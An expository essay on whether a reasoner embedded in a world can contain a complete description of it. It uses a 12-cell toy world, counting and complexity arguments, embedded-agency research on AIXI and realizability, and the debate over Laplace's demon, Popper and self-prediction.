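# Whether part of the world can hold a complete description of the whole world

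## The question and a small example world

A library, a brain or a computer is a physical object inside the universe. If a library held a complete account of the universe, that account would have to describe the library too, including its shelves, the ink on its pages and the account itself. Philosophers, physicists and computer scientists have asked whether any such object could contain a complete and correct account of everything, including itself. *Physical unknowables* uses the term "embedded" for observers who cannot step outside the universe to examine it.

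In *Can We Know the Universe?*, the astronomer Carl Sagan (1979) considered whether a brain could know a microgram of table salt, a barely visible speck with about 10¹⁶ atoms. He estimated that a brain has 10¹¹ neurons with about a thousand connections each. If each connection holds one bit, the brain can hold at most 10¹⁴ bits. That is one bit for every hundred atoms, too few to record each atom's position separately. But the atoms in a flawless crystal sit in a regular array, and Sagan thought about 10 bits would then fix all their positions. Whether the brain has enough room therefore depends on how regular the salt is and on what "knowing" it requires. If the universe's particles obeyed no laws at all, knowing the universe would take a brain at least as massive as the universe.

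Unlike someone studying salt, someone studying the universe is part of what they study. *Embedded World-Models*, an essay by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that to model its surroundings in every detail, an agent would have to model itself in every detail, and that this self-model would have to be as big as the whole agent.

### A world of twelve cells

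Much of the disagreement depends on what words such as "contain" and "know" mean, and a very small world makes them easier to define precisely. The example world consists only of a row of 12 cells, each holding 0 or 1. Cells 9 to 12 are the memory of a reasoner, the part of this world whose state is supposed to represent the world. Cells 1 to 8 are everything else. A gap separates the two parts in writing, so in 10000000 0110 the memory holds 0110.

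The state of a system is everything that is true of it at one moment. The state of the whole row is a list of 12 digits, and there are 2¹² = 4,096 such lists. The memory has four cells and therefore 2⁴ = 16 states. Each memory state occurs in 256 states of the whole row, one for each way of filling the other eight cells.

Information theory measures such numbers by their logarithms. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, called the base-2 unit a "bit", a word suggested by J. W. Tukey. A relay with two stable positions can store one bit, and N relays, which have 2ᴺ states between them, can store N bits. The capacity of a system is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states it can take, so the row has a capacity of 12 bits and the memory has 4. Capacity depends on how many states a system can take, not on which one it is in, so a row of twelve zeros has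 the same capacity as a scrambled one. Warren Weaver made the same point about messages in Shannon and Weaver (1949), *The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, where he explained that information in this technical sense concerns what a person could say more than what the person does say.

The row also needs a law. At every tick of a clock, the digits in cells 1 to 7 each move one cell to the right, the digit in cell 8 moves to cell 1, and the digits in the memory cells do not change. For example, 10000000 0110 becomes 01000000 0110 after one tick, and after eight ticks the row is back where it began. This law is deterministic, meaning that it allows only one next state for each present state.

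Researchers use larger worlds of this kind to study learning agents. In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) treat an agent as a finite patch of cells in an unbounded grid. Their example is the Game of Life, in which each cell is black or white and all cells follow the same local rule. They prove that such an agent's capacity cannot exceed the size of its internal state space, and however large the designer makes that space, the surrounding grid always has more states.

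Four digits describe something only when paired with a decoder, a rule that assigns a world-state to each memory-state. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2004) allows a decoder to be any function from code words to the things described, provided that sender and receiver agree on it beforehand. One decoder for the row is "write the memory's digits three times", which turns 0110 into 01100110 0110. Another is "put eight zeros in front", which turns the same memory into 00000000 0110.

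The decoder can contain nearly all of the content. In Weaver's example, a relay has two positions, one standing for the whole King James Bible and the other for the word "Yes". A single bit is enough to pick out the Bible because the receiver already has the text. In Sagan's crystal example, 10 bits can only choose among 1,024 alternatives, so the knowledge of how sodium and chlorine atoms line up must be stored elsewhere. Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues (2012), in *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines*, hold that a fair measure of compression adds the length of the decompression instructions to the length of the compressed text. In the 12-cell world, the row doesn't contain the instruction "write it three times", so the memory describes the whole only with the help of a decoder from outside.

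### Four meanings of "containing the world"

If containing the whole row means having a different state for each state the world might be in, the four memory cells cannot contain it, because they have only 16 states and the world has 4,096. Shannon set this standard for communication systems because they have to work for every message in the set, since the designer does not know which one people will send.

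The claim might instead be that the memory describes the one state the world is actually in. Suppose the row is 01100110 0110 and the decoder writes the memory's digits three times. The memory holds 0110, so the decoder produces 01100110 0110, which is correct for every cell, including the memory cells themselves. This works for only 16 of the 4,096 states, those in which the same four digits appear three times in a row. In 01100111 0110, the same memory and decoder get cell 8 wrong. Whether the description is correct also depends on the time. One tick after the start, the outer cells read 00110011 while the memory still holds 0110, and the description stays false until the fourth tick, when the original pattern returns. A defender can reply that the memory describes the starting state and that the later states follow from it by the law.

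That reply introduces a further ability, computing any fact about the world on request. For example, the starting state and the law determine what cell 3 will hold after 1,000,001 ticks. The row repeats every eight ticks and 1,000,000 is a multiple of eight, so the outer cells will hold 00110011, as they do after one tick, and cell 3 will hold 1. But something has to do this arithmetic, and the memory has no spare cells. Just recording which of the 12 cells the question is about takes four binary digits, and writing them into the memory would erase the description.

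In MIRI's essay, Demski and Garrabrant write that a small agent might know the true physics and initial conditions of its world and still be able to infer the consequences only very roughly. They call the agent's remaining doubt logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about what follows from things it already believes.

More room is not always enough for a system to predict itself. Svozil (2016), in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, proves that a deterministic system able to run any program can hold a complete description of itself. The proof uses a program that outputs its own code whatever input it receives. Even so, the system cannot predict everything it will do, because no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether that program will ever stop. This obstacle does not arise in the 12-cell row, which has only 4,096 states, so any run must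 soon repeat itself. Somebody outside the row with enough space to work could answer every question about it, and the reasoner inside cannot do so only because it lacks that space.

Svozil treats how anyone could obtain such a description as a separate question, because no general method can infer the rules behind arbitrary behaviour. So "containing the world" can also mean having found out that the description is true. Under the law of shifting digits, nothing outside the memory affects it. If 0110 fits the world, it fits by luck, because the memory also holds 0110 in the 255 other states where the description is wrong. A different law could let the reasoner observe other cells. For example, cells 9 to 12 could copy the digits of cells 5 to 8 at each tick. The memory would then hold evidence about four cells, but it would be full, and cells 1 to 4 could still hold any of 16 patterns.

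*Undecidable classical properties of observers* proves that no observer can perfectly observe every property of his own state. Asking a better-placed observer doesn't get round this, because he would still have to observe the answer correctly. The proof rules out only perfect self-observation, so an observer can still have a rough but useful picture of himself.

### Algorithmic complexity and entropy

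One measure of how much room a description needs is algorithmic complexity, written K(x), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a string of digits x and halts. According to Grünwald and Vitányi, a program of fixed size can print a string of n zeros given n, and n takes roughly log n + 2 log log n bits to write in a form whose end a machine can recognise. For a million zeros, that is about 29 bits on top of the fixed program. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no such short program, because among all strings of a given length, at most one in 1,024 has a program at least 10 bits shorter than the string. No program can compute K(x) for every x.

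K(x) depends somewhat on the programming language, but switching languages changes it by no more than a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates between them. This hardly matters for a million digits, but for 12 digits the constant can outweigh everything else, as Soler-Toscano and colleagues point out. To get usable values for short strings, they had to study the output of a whole class of some 26 trillion tiny computers and count how often each string appeared. Statements about K are therefore safest for long rows, and the 12-cell world can only illustrate them loosely.

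Entropy measures how many detailed states fit a coarse description. Goldstein, Lebowitz and colleagues (2019), in *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics*, define Ludwig Boltzmann's version as k log W, where k is Boltzmann's constant and W is the volume of the set of detailed states that look the same on the large scale. In the toy world, W is the number of such states. Suppose the coarse description gives only how many of the 12 cells hold a 1. "No 1s" fits one state, so the entropy is zero. "Six 1s" fits 924 states, so the entropy is log₂ 924, or about 9.85 bits. The row's capacity is 12 bits, so this description supplies about 2.15 bits and leaves the rest unspecified.

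Physicists disagree about what this leftover is. *The Indefinite Logarithm, Logarithmic Units, and the Nature of Entropy* treats entropy as the unknown part of a system's information, so whether information counts as entropy depends on what somebody knows. Goldstein and colleagues argue against basing thermodynamic entropy on an observer's ignorance. They treat it as a property of the individual system, once someone has decided which states count as looking alike. The count of 924 states is the same on either view.

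Entropy measures how many alternatives a description leaves open, while algorithmic complexity measures how hard it is to spell out one of them, so the two can differ greatly. A row of a million cells that alternates 0, 1, 0, 1 to the end has a tiny algorithmic complexity, because a very short program produces it. But under the coarse description "half the cells hold a 1", its entropy is within about a dozen bits of a million, the same as for any scrambled row with equal numbers of each digit. Conversely, Grünwald and Vitányi note that a source able to send only two messages has an entropy of at most one bit, although each message may be arbitrarily complex. If a short program can compute a source's probabilities, however, the mean complexity of its outputs is close to its entropy.

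In 1989, the physicist Wojciech Zurek proposed defining physical entropy as the sum of the information still missing about a system and the algorithmic complexity of the data already in hand, according to the abstract reprinted in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025). A reasoner who reads four unknown cells of the row has four fewer bits missing, but the record may take four bits to store. Under this definition, learning about the world replaces missing information with stored data, and the total falls only when the data turn out to have a pattern.

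### The main answers

One answer is that a part has fewer states than the whole and so cannot represent every state the whole could be in. Another is that a perfect predictor, such as the all-knowing intellect Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined, would have to stand outside the world it predicts. A more hopeful answer is that a world with regular laws may have a description short enough to fit inside it, as Sagan's crystal does. Some people hold that a less detailed model, with tables and chairs but no atoms, is enough for any purpose a reasoner has. Others say the reasoner should store very little, since it can look at the world whenever a question comes up.

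## The view that a part has too few states to represent the whole

The storage argument holds that a reasoner inside the world has too little room for an exact model of it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the argument with two imagined characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside it, and his mind is large enough to hold the whole game, along with every other game he might be playing. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to understand, so she is smaller than it. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that she cannot store even one accurate, detailed hypothesis about it. Such a hypothesis would have to include a full-size model of Emmy herself.

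They target a family of idealised reasoners that resemble Alexei. A Bayesian reasoner starts with a list of possible worlds, gives each a probability and adjusts the probabilities as observations come in. The reasoner has to store this list. For the 12-cell row, the list would have 4,096 entries, and just marking which ones the observations have ruled out would take 4,096 bits, one per entry, but the reasoner in cells 9 to 12 has only four bits.

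AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, has a far longer list, containing every environment that a computer program could generate. A program of length ℓ bits gets the weight 2^−ℓ, so short programs count for more. AIXI drops the programs whose output disagrees with what it has seen and picks the action with the highest expected reward under the remaining weights. No computer could run AIXI, although one could run any of the environments on its list. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents "dualistic", because the agent is made of a more powerful sort of stuff than its surroundings. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, makes the same complaint about Solomonoff induction, the prediction method that AIXI uses. It succeeds "by simply being larger than the environment", which a reasoner inside the environment cannot do.

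### The counting proof

The claim that a part has too few states to represent the whole has an exact version with a short proof. Let M be the set of memory states and R the set of states of everything else, with sizes |M| and |R|. A state of the world is a pair (m, r), so there are |M| × |R| world states. A decoder d assigns one world state d(m) to each memory state m. When the world is in state (m, r), the memory describes it correctly only if d(m) = (m, r).

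For any given m, d(m) is a single pair, so the equation can hold for at most one r. Therefore, at most |M| of the |M| × |R| world-states, or 1/|R| of them, contain a correct description of themselves. In the 12-cell row, that is at most 16 of 4,096 states, or 1 in 256.

Both decoders from the earlier example are right in sixteen states, the most possible for any decoder. Some decoders are right in fewer, and one that flips every memory digit, so that 0110 stands for a world whose memory holds 1001, is never right.

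The limit is the same if each memory-state stands for a set of probabilities over world-states instead of a single world-state. The probabilities for each of the 16 memory-states add up to 1, so the probabilities assigned to the true state, summed over all 4,096 cases, come to at most 16. The average is again at most 1 in 256. A reasoner that has learned nothing about cells 1 to 8, and spreads its belief evenly over their 256 patterns, gets exactly this average.

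### Where the shortage comes from

Demski and Garrabrant's wording suggests that the reasoner's need to describe itself causes much of the difficulty. In the counting proof, however, self-description adds no difficulty, because a freely chosen decoder can let each memory-state stand for itself as well as for whatever else it represents. The decoder "put eight zeros in front" describes the memory cells correctly in all 4,096 states, and its mistakes all concern cells 1 to 8.

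The fraction 1/|R| does not depend on the size of the memory because it counts every state of the row, including those in which the reasoner has never looked at its surroundings and could be right only by luck. Suppose instead that the reasoner can inspect cells 1 to 8 and then set its memory as it likes. There are 256 possible patterns outside the memory, and each of the 16 memory states can represent only one of them, so the reasoner can succeed for at most 16 of the 256 patterns. In general, it can succeed for at most |M| of the |R| patterns. This second limit does depend on the size of the memory, and it disappears once the memory has as many states as the rest of the world.

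For example, let cells 7 to 12 be the memory, and let the decoder write the memory's six digits twice. If the reasoner copies cells 1 to 6 into its memory, the decoder's output completely and correctly describes all 12 cells, including the memory, whatever cells 1 to 6 hold. Half of this world can therefore describe all of it, because the memory needs enough capacity for the rest of the world but no extra capacity for itself.

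This does not help a reasoner as small as a person or a planet, because the rest of the universe is so much larger. In the unbounded grid that Lewandowski and colleagues study, enlarging the agent never makes it large enough. In practice, a reasoner also has sensors, wiring and a decoding mechanism, and whatever lies outside the memory counts as part of R, so describing it takes up room in the memory. If the self-description also needs its own part of the memory, as a map on the ground covers its own patch of ground, there may be a regress, which is a separate argument.

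### What the proof assumes

The proof is simple arithmetic, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject one of its assumptions. Some people accept the arithmetic and conclude that a perfect predictor cannot be part of the world it predicts.

This view assumes that the world has finitely many states. But part of an infinite set can have as many members as the whole set. The even numbers, for example, can be paired one to one with all the whole numbers. A memory with infinitely many states might therefore have enough to represent a world with infinitely many. A memory with finitely many states would fall even further short in an infinite world. Which case applies to our world depends on how much information matter can store.

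The proof also assumes that the memory and the rest of the world are separate parts, each with its own state. Some physicists who work on gravity dispute this. They argue that one region of space may already contain information about the whole, in which case the world can't be cleanly divided into separate parts.

Even if the world splits, some combinations of m and r might never occur. If every possible row consisted of the same four digits written three times, there would be only 16 possible worlds, and the four memory cells could describe every one. People who expect a short description of the universe either assume a restriction like this or ask only for a description of the one world that exists and choose a decoder to suit it. A law of nature does not by itself supply the restriction. The law of shifting digits, for example, is regular but allows all 4,096 states as starting points.

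The decoder must also stay the same from one world-state to the next. A reasoner that looks up facts when asked does not meet this condition. If it answers "what is in cell 3?" by reading cell 3, the same memory-state 0110 goes with different answers in different worlds. The reasoner has access to the facts, but its memory need not store them.

Finally, the proof assumes that a correct description must get every cell right. Suppose the reasoner needs to know only how many of cells 1 to 8 hold a 1. There are nine possible answers, from zero to eight, and four memory cells have 16 states, so the memory can hold the right answer for any outside pattern. Those who think a simplified model is enough reject this assumption. It is probably the easiest of the assumptions to give up, since hardly anyone needs to know the position of every atom.

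### A reasoner whose list leaves out the truth

A Bayesian reasoner that lacks room for the true world has to work with a list of false hypotheses. Statisticians call a problem "realizable" when the true process is on the list with a probability above zero. Game theorists say that such a list has a "grain of truth". *On the Relation between Realizable and Nonrealizable Cases of the Sequence Prediction* (2010) traces the realizable case back to Laplace, who assumed that tosses of a biased coin were independent. In *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, Hutter proves that when the truth is on the list, the reasoner's total expected loss stays close to that of someone who knew the true probabilities from the start.

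Even if none of a reasoner's hypotheses is true, there is a limit to how much worse it can predict than any one of them. MIRI's essay on embedded world-models explains this guarantee by treating the hypotheses as experts whom the reasoner trusts to different degrees. Let π(h) be the initial trust in expert h, and let h(e) be the probability that h gives to the observations e. The reasoner's probability for e is the sum of the experts' probabilities, weighted by initial trust, so it is at least π(h) × h(e). If loss is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to what happened, the reasoner's total loss exceeds that of expert h by at most −log₂ π(h) bits. For an expert with an initial trust of 1/1,024, this is 10 bits, no matter how many observations there are.

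The guarantee compares the reasoner only with its own experts, which may all be bad. Suppose the coin is fair, but the list contains only "heads three times in four" and "heads one time in four", with equal initial trust. Each head triples the odds for the first hypothesis, and each tail triples the odds for the second. When heads are ten ahead, the reasoner favours the first by more than 59,000 to 1. But a fair coin will later put tails ten ahead, making the reasoner just as sure of the second, and these reversals continue forever. Most of the time the reasoner gives heads a probability near 3/4 or 1/4, when the right figure is 1/2. The guarantee still holds, because the reasoner never falls more than one bit behind the better of its two hypotheses, but it keeps losing about a fifth of a bit per toss compared with somebody who knew that the coin was fair.

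MIRI's list of what can go wrong includes both of these failures, beliefs that oscillate forever and probabilities that don't match frequencies. The list also includes arbitrarily bad estimates of an average, bad estimates of hidden quantities, and failure to identify what causes what. The last two matter a good deal to someone who wants to understand the world and not just predict the next observation.

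A Bayesian mixture is sometimes not even the best way to use a list of false hypotheses. *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors* (2016) reports that, for some sets of models, every Bayesian predictor falls behind the best model in the set on at least one source of data, by an amount that grows in proportion to time. Another predictor, which is not a Bayesian mixture of those models, avoids this on every source. The result does not contradict the bounded-loss guarantee, which applies only to models that start with a probability above zero, because the set must be too large for every model in it to have one.

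AIXI has the bounded-loss guarantee against every predictor that a computer can run, so it predicts reasonably well even if the world is not computable. But good prediction does not ensure good action, and according to MIRI, nobody knows whether AIXI acts well without realizability. One result assumes that the environment is drawn from AIXI's own prior, which makes the result nearly true by definition. Another, for a version of AIXI that partly randomises its actions, assumes that the environment behaves like a program with access to coin tosses.

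Limiting the list to small worlds doesn't solve the problem either. Soares imagines a predictor that considers only programs shorter than some fixed length that run for at most t steps between observations. The predictor has to run for more than t steps to consult them all, and so does any world that contains it. It therefore gives zero probability to every world in which it exists. More memory wouldn't help, because the predictor lacks computing time. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), the researcher Vanessa Kosoy says of the same problem that the agent is "too big to fit into its own hypothesis space". She treats it as a special case of non-realizability. Her own approach, infra-Bayesianism, allows a hypothesis to be a set of probability distributions, so it can describe part of the world and leave the rest open.

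Wyeth and Hutter (2025) proved in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that this kind of failure can occur. They studied a version of AIXI that predicts its own actions and its observations as a single sequence. AIXI is harder to compute than anything on its list, so the process that produces its actions is not on the list. In the simplest environment they could find, each observation repeats the preceding action, yet for some sequences of actions the agent's predictions never settle on this rule. Rescaling the agent's probabilities so that they add up to 1 fixes this and lets it learn any deterministic environment of this kind. The proof covers the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether the agent would ever choose such a sequence itself.

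Realizability can hold again if the reasoner has unlimited resources. A "reflective oracle" is a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle, and it answers at random where any definite answer would lead to a contradiction. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses such oracles to construct agents whose hypotheses are whole universes with the agent inside. These agents predict their own actions along with everything else, and the true hypothesis is among those they consider. This agrees with the counting proof, in which self-description required nothing extra and the difficulty came from the size of the rest of the world. But the agents have unlimited computing power, so their success gives little reason to think Emmy could do the same.

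A finite agent might do better to keep revising an approximate model than to look for a final one. Continual-learning researchers call the idea behind this the "big world hypothesis". Lewandowski and colleagues formalise it with a goal they call interactivity, which is roughly how much an agent's past helps to predict complex future behaviour. They prove that an agent pursuing this goal does worse than it could if it ever stops learning. The result depends on the goal they chose, and an agent with a simple task in a part of the world where little changes could reasonably stop learning.

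### Defining intelligence for a part of the world

Accepting the limit leaves open what it would mean for a small reasoner to be as good as possible. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, answer with an agent that has no computer of its own. The environment stores the agent, runs it, and can alter or destroy it. Their definition has four ingredients:

- a maximum length l, in bits, for the agent's initial program
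- a probability distribution ρ, which describes how the environment develops from any given history
- a utility function, which scores each history
- a set of weights, which determine how much each moment counts

The best agent is the initial program of at most l bits that gives the highest expected total score when the environment runs it. The limit applies only at the start, and the agent may later grow as far as the environment allows.

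One of Orseau and Ring's examples uses the Game of Life. The agent starts as a square patch of cells, and some pattern inside it serves as its "heart". The score is 1 for every moment the heart survives and 0 afterwards. Moving patterns called gliders may come in from outside and destroy the heart, so a good initial patch avoids them. The patch may have to learn about its surroundings to do so, but the definition doesn't require it to contain a model of the world or of itself. They say this gets around the problem of self-reference, because the definition ranks programs by how well they do and not by how they reason.

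Someone still has to do the ranking. MIRI objects that the definition relies on a kind of super-intelligent designer who thinks about reality from outside and picks an agent to put into it. Soares points out that the user has to supply ρ, which already contains everything the user believes about the environment, so the definition explains little about how a reasoner inside that environment could form such beliefs. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a framework with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.

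In the 12-cell row, if l is four bits, there are 16 possible agents and 256 possible surroundings. To rank the agents across all surroundings, the designer has to consider 16 × 256 = 4,096 cases, which is the full list of world-states that the memory could not hold. The definition applies the storage limit to the agent but not to the designer.

Orseau and Ring write that genuine choice belongs to the programmers of the initial program, but that these programmers are also part of the environment, so the agent ultimately results from the world's initial conditions. They allow ρ to be an estimate and admit that people lack insight into the true one. A programmer inside the world can therefore use the definition with a rough guess at ρ, and it will pick out the best program for the world as guessed.

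## The view that a perfect predictor must stand outside the world

In 1814, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described an intellect that could know the entire past and future of the universe. Later writers named it Laplace's demon, and many have concluded that nothing inside the universe could do what it does. Their main argument starts from the fact that a predictor inside the world can affect what it predicts, and it does not depend on how much the predictor can store.

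### Laplace's passage

Laplace describes the intellect in an essay that grew out of a lecture he gave in 1795, available in English as *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1902). His chapter on the nature of probability begins by claiming that every event, however trivial, follows from the laws of nature as necessarily as the movements of the sun. He concludes that the present state of the universe is the effect of its previous state and the cause of the next one. The intellect he imagines knows all the forces in nature and the position of everything that exists at one instant. If it were vast enough to analyse these data, a single formula would give it the movements of the largest bodies and the lightest atom, and "nothing would be uncertain". Later writers add velocities to the data, since predicting motion with Newton's laws requires them.

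Astronomy was the closest people had come to this. Edmond Halley recognised that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 were the same object and predicted that it would return in late 1758 or early 1759. Alexis Clairaut later calculated how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its path, and predicted that it would pass closest to the Sun around the start of April 1759. Laplace thought that even astronomy at its best gives only "a feeble idea" of the intellect, from which the human mind will always remain "infinitely removed". He held that a molecule of air follows a path as certain as a planet's, and that the only difference between them comes from our ignorance.

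This ignorance is why people need probability. Suppose one of three urns, A, B and C, contains only black balls and the other two contain only white ones. Someone who knows nothing else should give a ball from C a one-in-three chance of being black. The contents of the urns don't change, but learning that A contains white balls raises the chance to one in two, and learning that B does too makes it certain that the ball is black.

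In *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility*, the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence (2026) calls the demon a straw man and says that Laplace's real point was the need for probability. Lawrence divides prediction into laws, data and computation, and says we can't predict perfectly because we lack enough of all three. "Straw man" is a slight exaggeration, since Laplace did believe that every event was certain in advance, but he did not claim that anything in nature could do what the demon does.

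Laplace also does not say where the intellect is. He gives it no body or memory, and he does not explain how it gets its data or whether it acts on what it knows. The Information Philosopher's *Laplace's Demon* asks where it would keep all this information. In the 12-cell row, the intellect could be someone watching the cells from outside with plenty of paper. If it were instead the memory in cells 9 to 12, it would also have to predict itself.

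### Popper's two kinds of determinism

The philosopher Karl Popper put the predictor inside the world, first in a 1950 paper and later in his book *The Open Universe* (1982). He separated two claims that people often treat as one. The first, which he called metaphysical determinism, is that the whole future is already settled. The biologist John Maynard Smith, reviewing the book in the London Review of Books, compares this to a film whose later frames already exist although the audience has not seen them. Popper believed the future was open but accepted that nobody could refute metaphysical determinism.

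The second claim, which Popper called "scientific" determinism, is that a predictor inside the world could work out any future event as precisely as anyone liked, given the laws and good enough measurements. Popper thought this was false even in a world that obeyed Newton's physics exactly. Conversely, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* points out that parts of a world could be highly predictable even if the world were not deterministic.

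One of Popper's reasons was that there is no general answer to how precisely a predictor must measure the present before it can promise a forecast with a given margin of error. He pointed to chaotic systems, where a tiny difference at the start can become enormous.

His other main reason is that no predictor can foresee all of its own predictions. Agassi (2022), in *Versions of Determinism*, traces the idea to the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who observed that once people know a future prediction of theirs, it is no longer in the future. If a scientist knew on Monday what she would discover on Friday, she would have discovered it on Monday. Agassi's example is Karl Marx, who noticed that larger steam engines were more efficient and predicted that big capital would drive out small producers. Soon after Marx died, electric motors made small workshops profitable again, which he could have foreseen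 only by predicting the new technology.

Adding a second predictor to forecast the first one's predictions doesn't help, because the two together form a larger predictor with the same difficulty.

This reasoning shows that a predictor cannot foresee its own discoveries, but it could still foresee that it will repeat an old prediction. Poincaré's observation alone does not rule out a demon that knew everything from the beginning, because such a demon would never discover anything. Popper's case is stronger against a predictor that has to calculate, which cannot have the result before it finishes calculating. One version is named after Tristram Shandy, the fictional autobiographer who lives faster than he can write. In this version, the predictor never finishes describing its own latest description.

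Agassi doubts that Popper refuted scientific determinism. By Popper's own standard, a scientific theory must be consistent and conflict with some possible observation. If Popper was right that a world containing a perfect predictor is contradictory, his "scientific" determinism was never a scientific theory. Other testable forms of determinism might remain unrefuted, such as Newton's mechanics together with a complete list of the forces in nature. This is a fair criticism of what Popper said he had achieved, but it doesn't show that a perfect predictor could exist inside the world.

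Maynard Smith had already rejected Laplace's argument on the grounds that no calculator smaller than the universe could contain the necessary information. Popper's argument about self-prediction differs from this storage argument because it would apply to a calculator with any amount of storage.

### An oracle and a contrary machine

Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, asks what would happen if a perfect predictor had to announce its forecasts. She defines a "natural oracle" as a part of the universe that can predict all future events from its knowledge of the past. If the laws and the present state determine everything that happens later, such an oracle seems possible, given enough data and computing power.

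Ismael then adds a box with a red light and a green light. Anyone can type in a prediction of which light the box will flash, and the box flashes the other one. Such a box is deterministic and easy to build. A few lines of code that print 0 when the input is 1, and 1 when the input is 0, would do the same thing. If the oracle has to type in its own prediction, it cannot type the right answer, even with unlimited time and computing power, because the box will flash whichever light it didn't type.

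The box might jam or the oracle might make a mistake, so this is not a strict contradiction. But then the universe would have to begin in a way that made something go wrong every time anybody ran the test. Time-travel stories rely on the same kind of luck when a traveller who tries to kill his grandfather always slips on a banana peel. Ismael thinks it would be surprising to need such a beginning in ordinary space and time, where deterministic laws place no such restriction on how things begin. She concludes that the mistake was to suppose that determinism makes oracles possible.

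Under determinism, the total state of the world settles the future. But under Newton's laws, even if the oracle has recorded a vast number of past events, those events do not settle what the box will do a moment later, because a body missing from the record could exert a force on the box. The oracle also needs to know that nothing is missing, and Ismael argues that it cannot learn this by collecting more local facts.

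An oracle on Earth that forecasts next year's events lacks some of the facts that will decide them, because no influence travels faster than light. Something half a light year away can affect what happens here a year from now, but no signal about its present condition can have reached us yet. Ismael says that, in this sense, information about the total state of the world is information from the future.

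Her argument about missing facts depends on what kind of space and time the world has. She discusses Newton's physics and special relativity but leaves general relativity aside. In a small closed world such as the 12-cell row, a reasoner might simply know that there are exactly 12 cells.

Announcing a prediction causes trouble even when no facts are missing, because the prediction is one of the causes of the event. The oracle has to predict what it will type before it can predict the box. It then has to change its prediction about the box, which changes what it will type, and so on.

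The row can show this with a different law. Suppose that at every tick cell 1 takes the opposite of the digit in cell 9, while the other cells stay the same. If the reasoner uses cell 9 to announce what cell 1 will hold after the next tick, the announcement is always wrong, because a 0 in cell 9 puts a 1 in cell 1 and a 1 puts a 0 there. The prediction is a single binary digit, so a lack of room doesn't explain the failure. Someone outside the row who reads cell 9 can predict cell 1.

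Some predictions can come true even after they are announced. The physicist David Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, rejects an older claim that a forecast can never allow for the effect of someone learning it, and cites control theory as a counterexample. Suppose that announcing a turnout of p per cent at an election makes the real turnout 30 + p/2 per cent. A forecast of 50 is wrong, because it produces a turnout of 55, but a forecast of 60 comes true. No forecast comes true for the box, because each colour leads to the other.

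For some questions, every answer is correct. If someone asks the oracle whether the answer it is about to display is "yes", it can correctly display either "yes" or "no". Ismael thinks decisions work similarly. People who ask themselves what they will decide cannot get the answer wrong, because whatever they settle on is the decision.

### A demon that keeps silent

A defender of the demon can reply that the demon doesn't have to announce its predictions. In the row with the contrary law, cell 9 might hold 0 while cell 10 holds 1. Nothing responds to cell 10, so the reasoner can use it to store a correct prediction that cell 1 will hold 1. Agassi mentions a fictional case of the same strategy from Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* stories, in which Hari Seldon predicts the course of history and makes the people in power forget the prediction so they won't defeat it.

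Announcing a prediction can make it false if it is about people who would react to hearing it, such as voters or investors, so a forecaster has reason to keep it secret. Secrecy is hardly necessary when the subject won't react. One of Ismael's examples is the effect of lower temperatures on the tides in New Zealand, which will be the same whatever a forecaster says.

A demon that keeps its predictions to itself still affects the world if it acts on them. Ismael describes a robot that has to avoid moving objects. To predict whether an object will hit it, the robot must account for its own movements, which depend on what it predicts and chooses. A demon could avoid this problem only by never using its knowledge.

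A predictor also cannot keep a prediction secret from itself. The physicist Seth Lloyd has argued that people feel free because they generally have no quicker way to find out what they will decide than to decide. Ismael replies that a faster method would not remove the real obstacle, because someone who ran a fast simulation of their own decision could look at the result and do the opposite.

In 1965 the philosopher Michael Scriven described a machine that can defy a prediction without hearing it. The machine has the same information as the predictor, repeats the predictor's calculation and then does the opposite of the result. Keeping the prediction secret doesn't prevent this, although the predictor might still succeed if the machine has to act before it finishes calculating. Ismael prefers the version in which the prediction is announced, because calculating speed is then irrelevant.

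Even a demon that only thinks cannot answer every question about its own world. In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) defines an "inference device" as anything in a universe that can take up a yes-or-no question and reach an answer, whether by observing, remembering, predicting or controlling. He proves that every such device has some question it cannot reliably answer. For example, someone could ask the demon this morning whether the universe at noon will be in one of the states that follow from the demon's having thought "no". Whichever answer the demon thinks, the opposite is true. The theorem rests on this contradiction rather than on a lack of storage, so it holds even in a finite universe without chaos and for a device with unlimited computing power. A different device may be able to answer a question that the first cannot, and Wolpert says only that Laplace was wrong "in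 a limited sense".

### What the outside position provides

An intellect outside the world could have unlimited storage, have no effect on events and have no need to describe itself. Laplace's demon is usually pictured with all three advantages, but a predictor could have one without the others.

An observer outside the world can still have too little memory to describe it. Somebody who looks at the 12-cell row from outside but can remember only four bits cannot store all 12 digits. A memory inside the row can be large enough, as the six-cell one was, but even unlimited memory does not help an oracle that must type its prediction into Ismael's box.

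Self-description is harder for a predictor than for a memory that describes a single moment. In the counting proof, a memory-state could stand for itself without needing anything extra. A predictor also has to foresee its own later states, including answers it has not yet worked out. It could leave itself out and predict only the rest of the world, but only if the rest of the world does not respond to it. If the box responds to the oracle, predicting the box requires predicting the oracle too.

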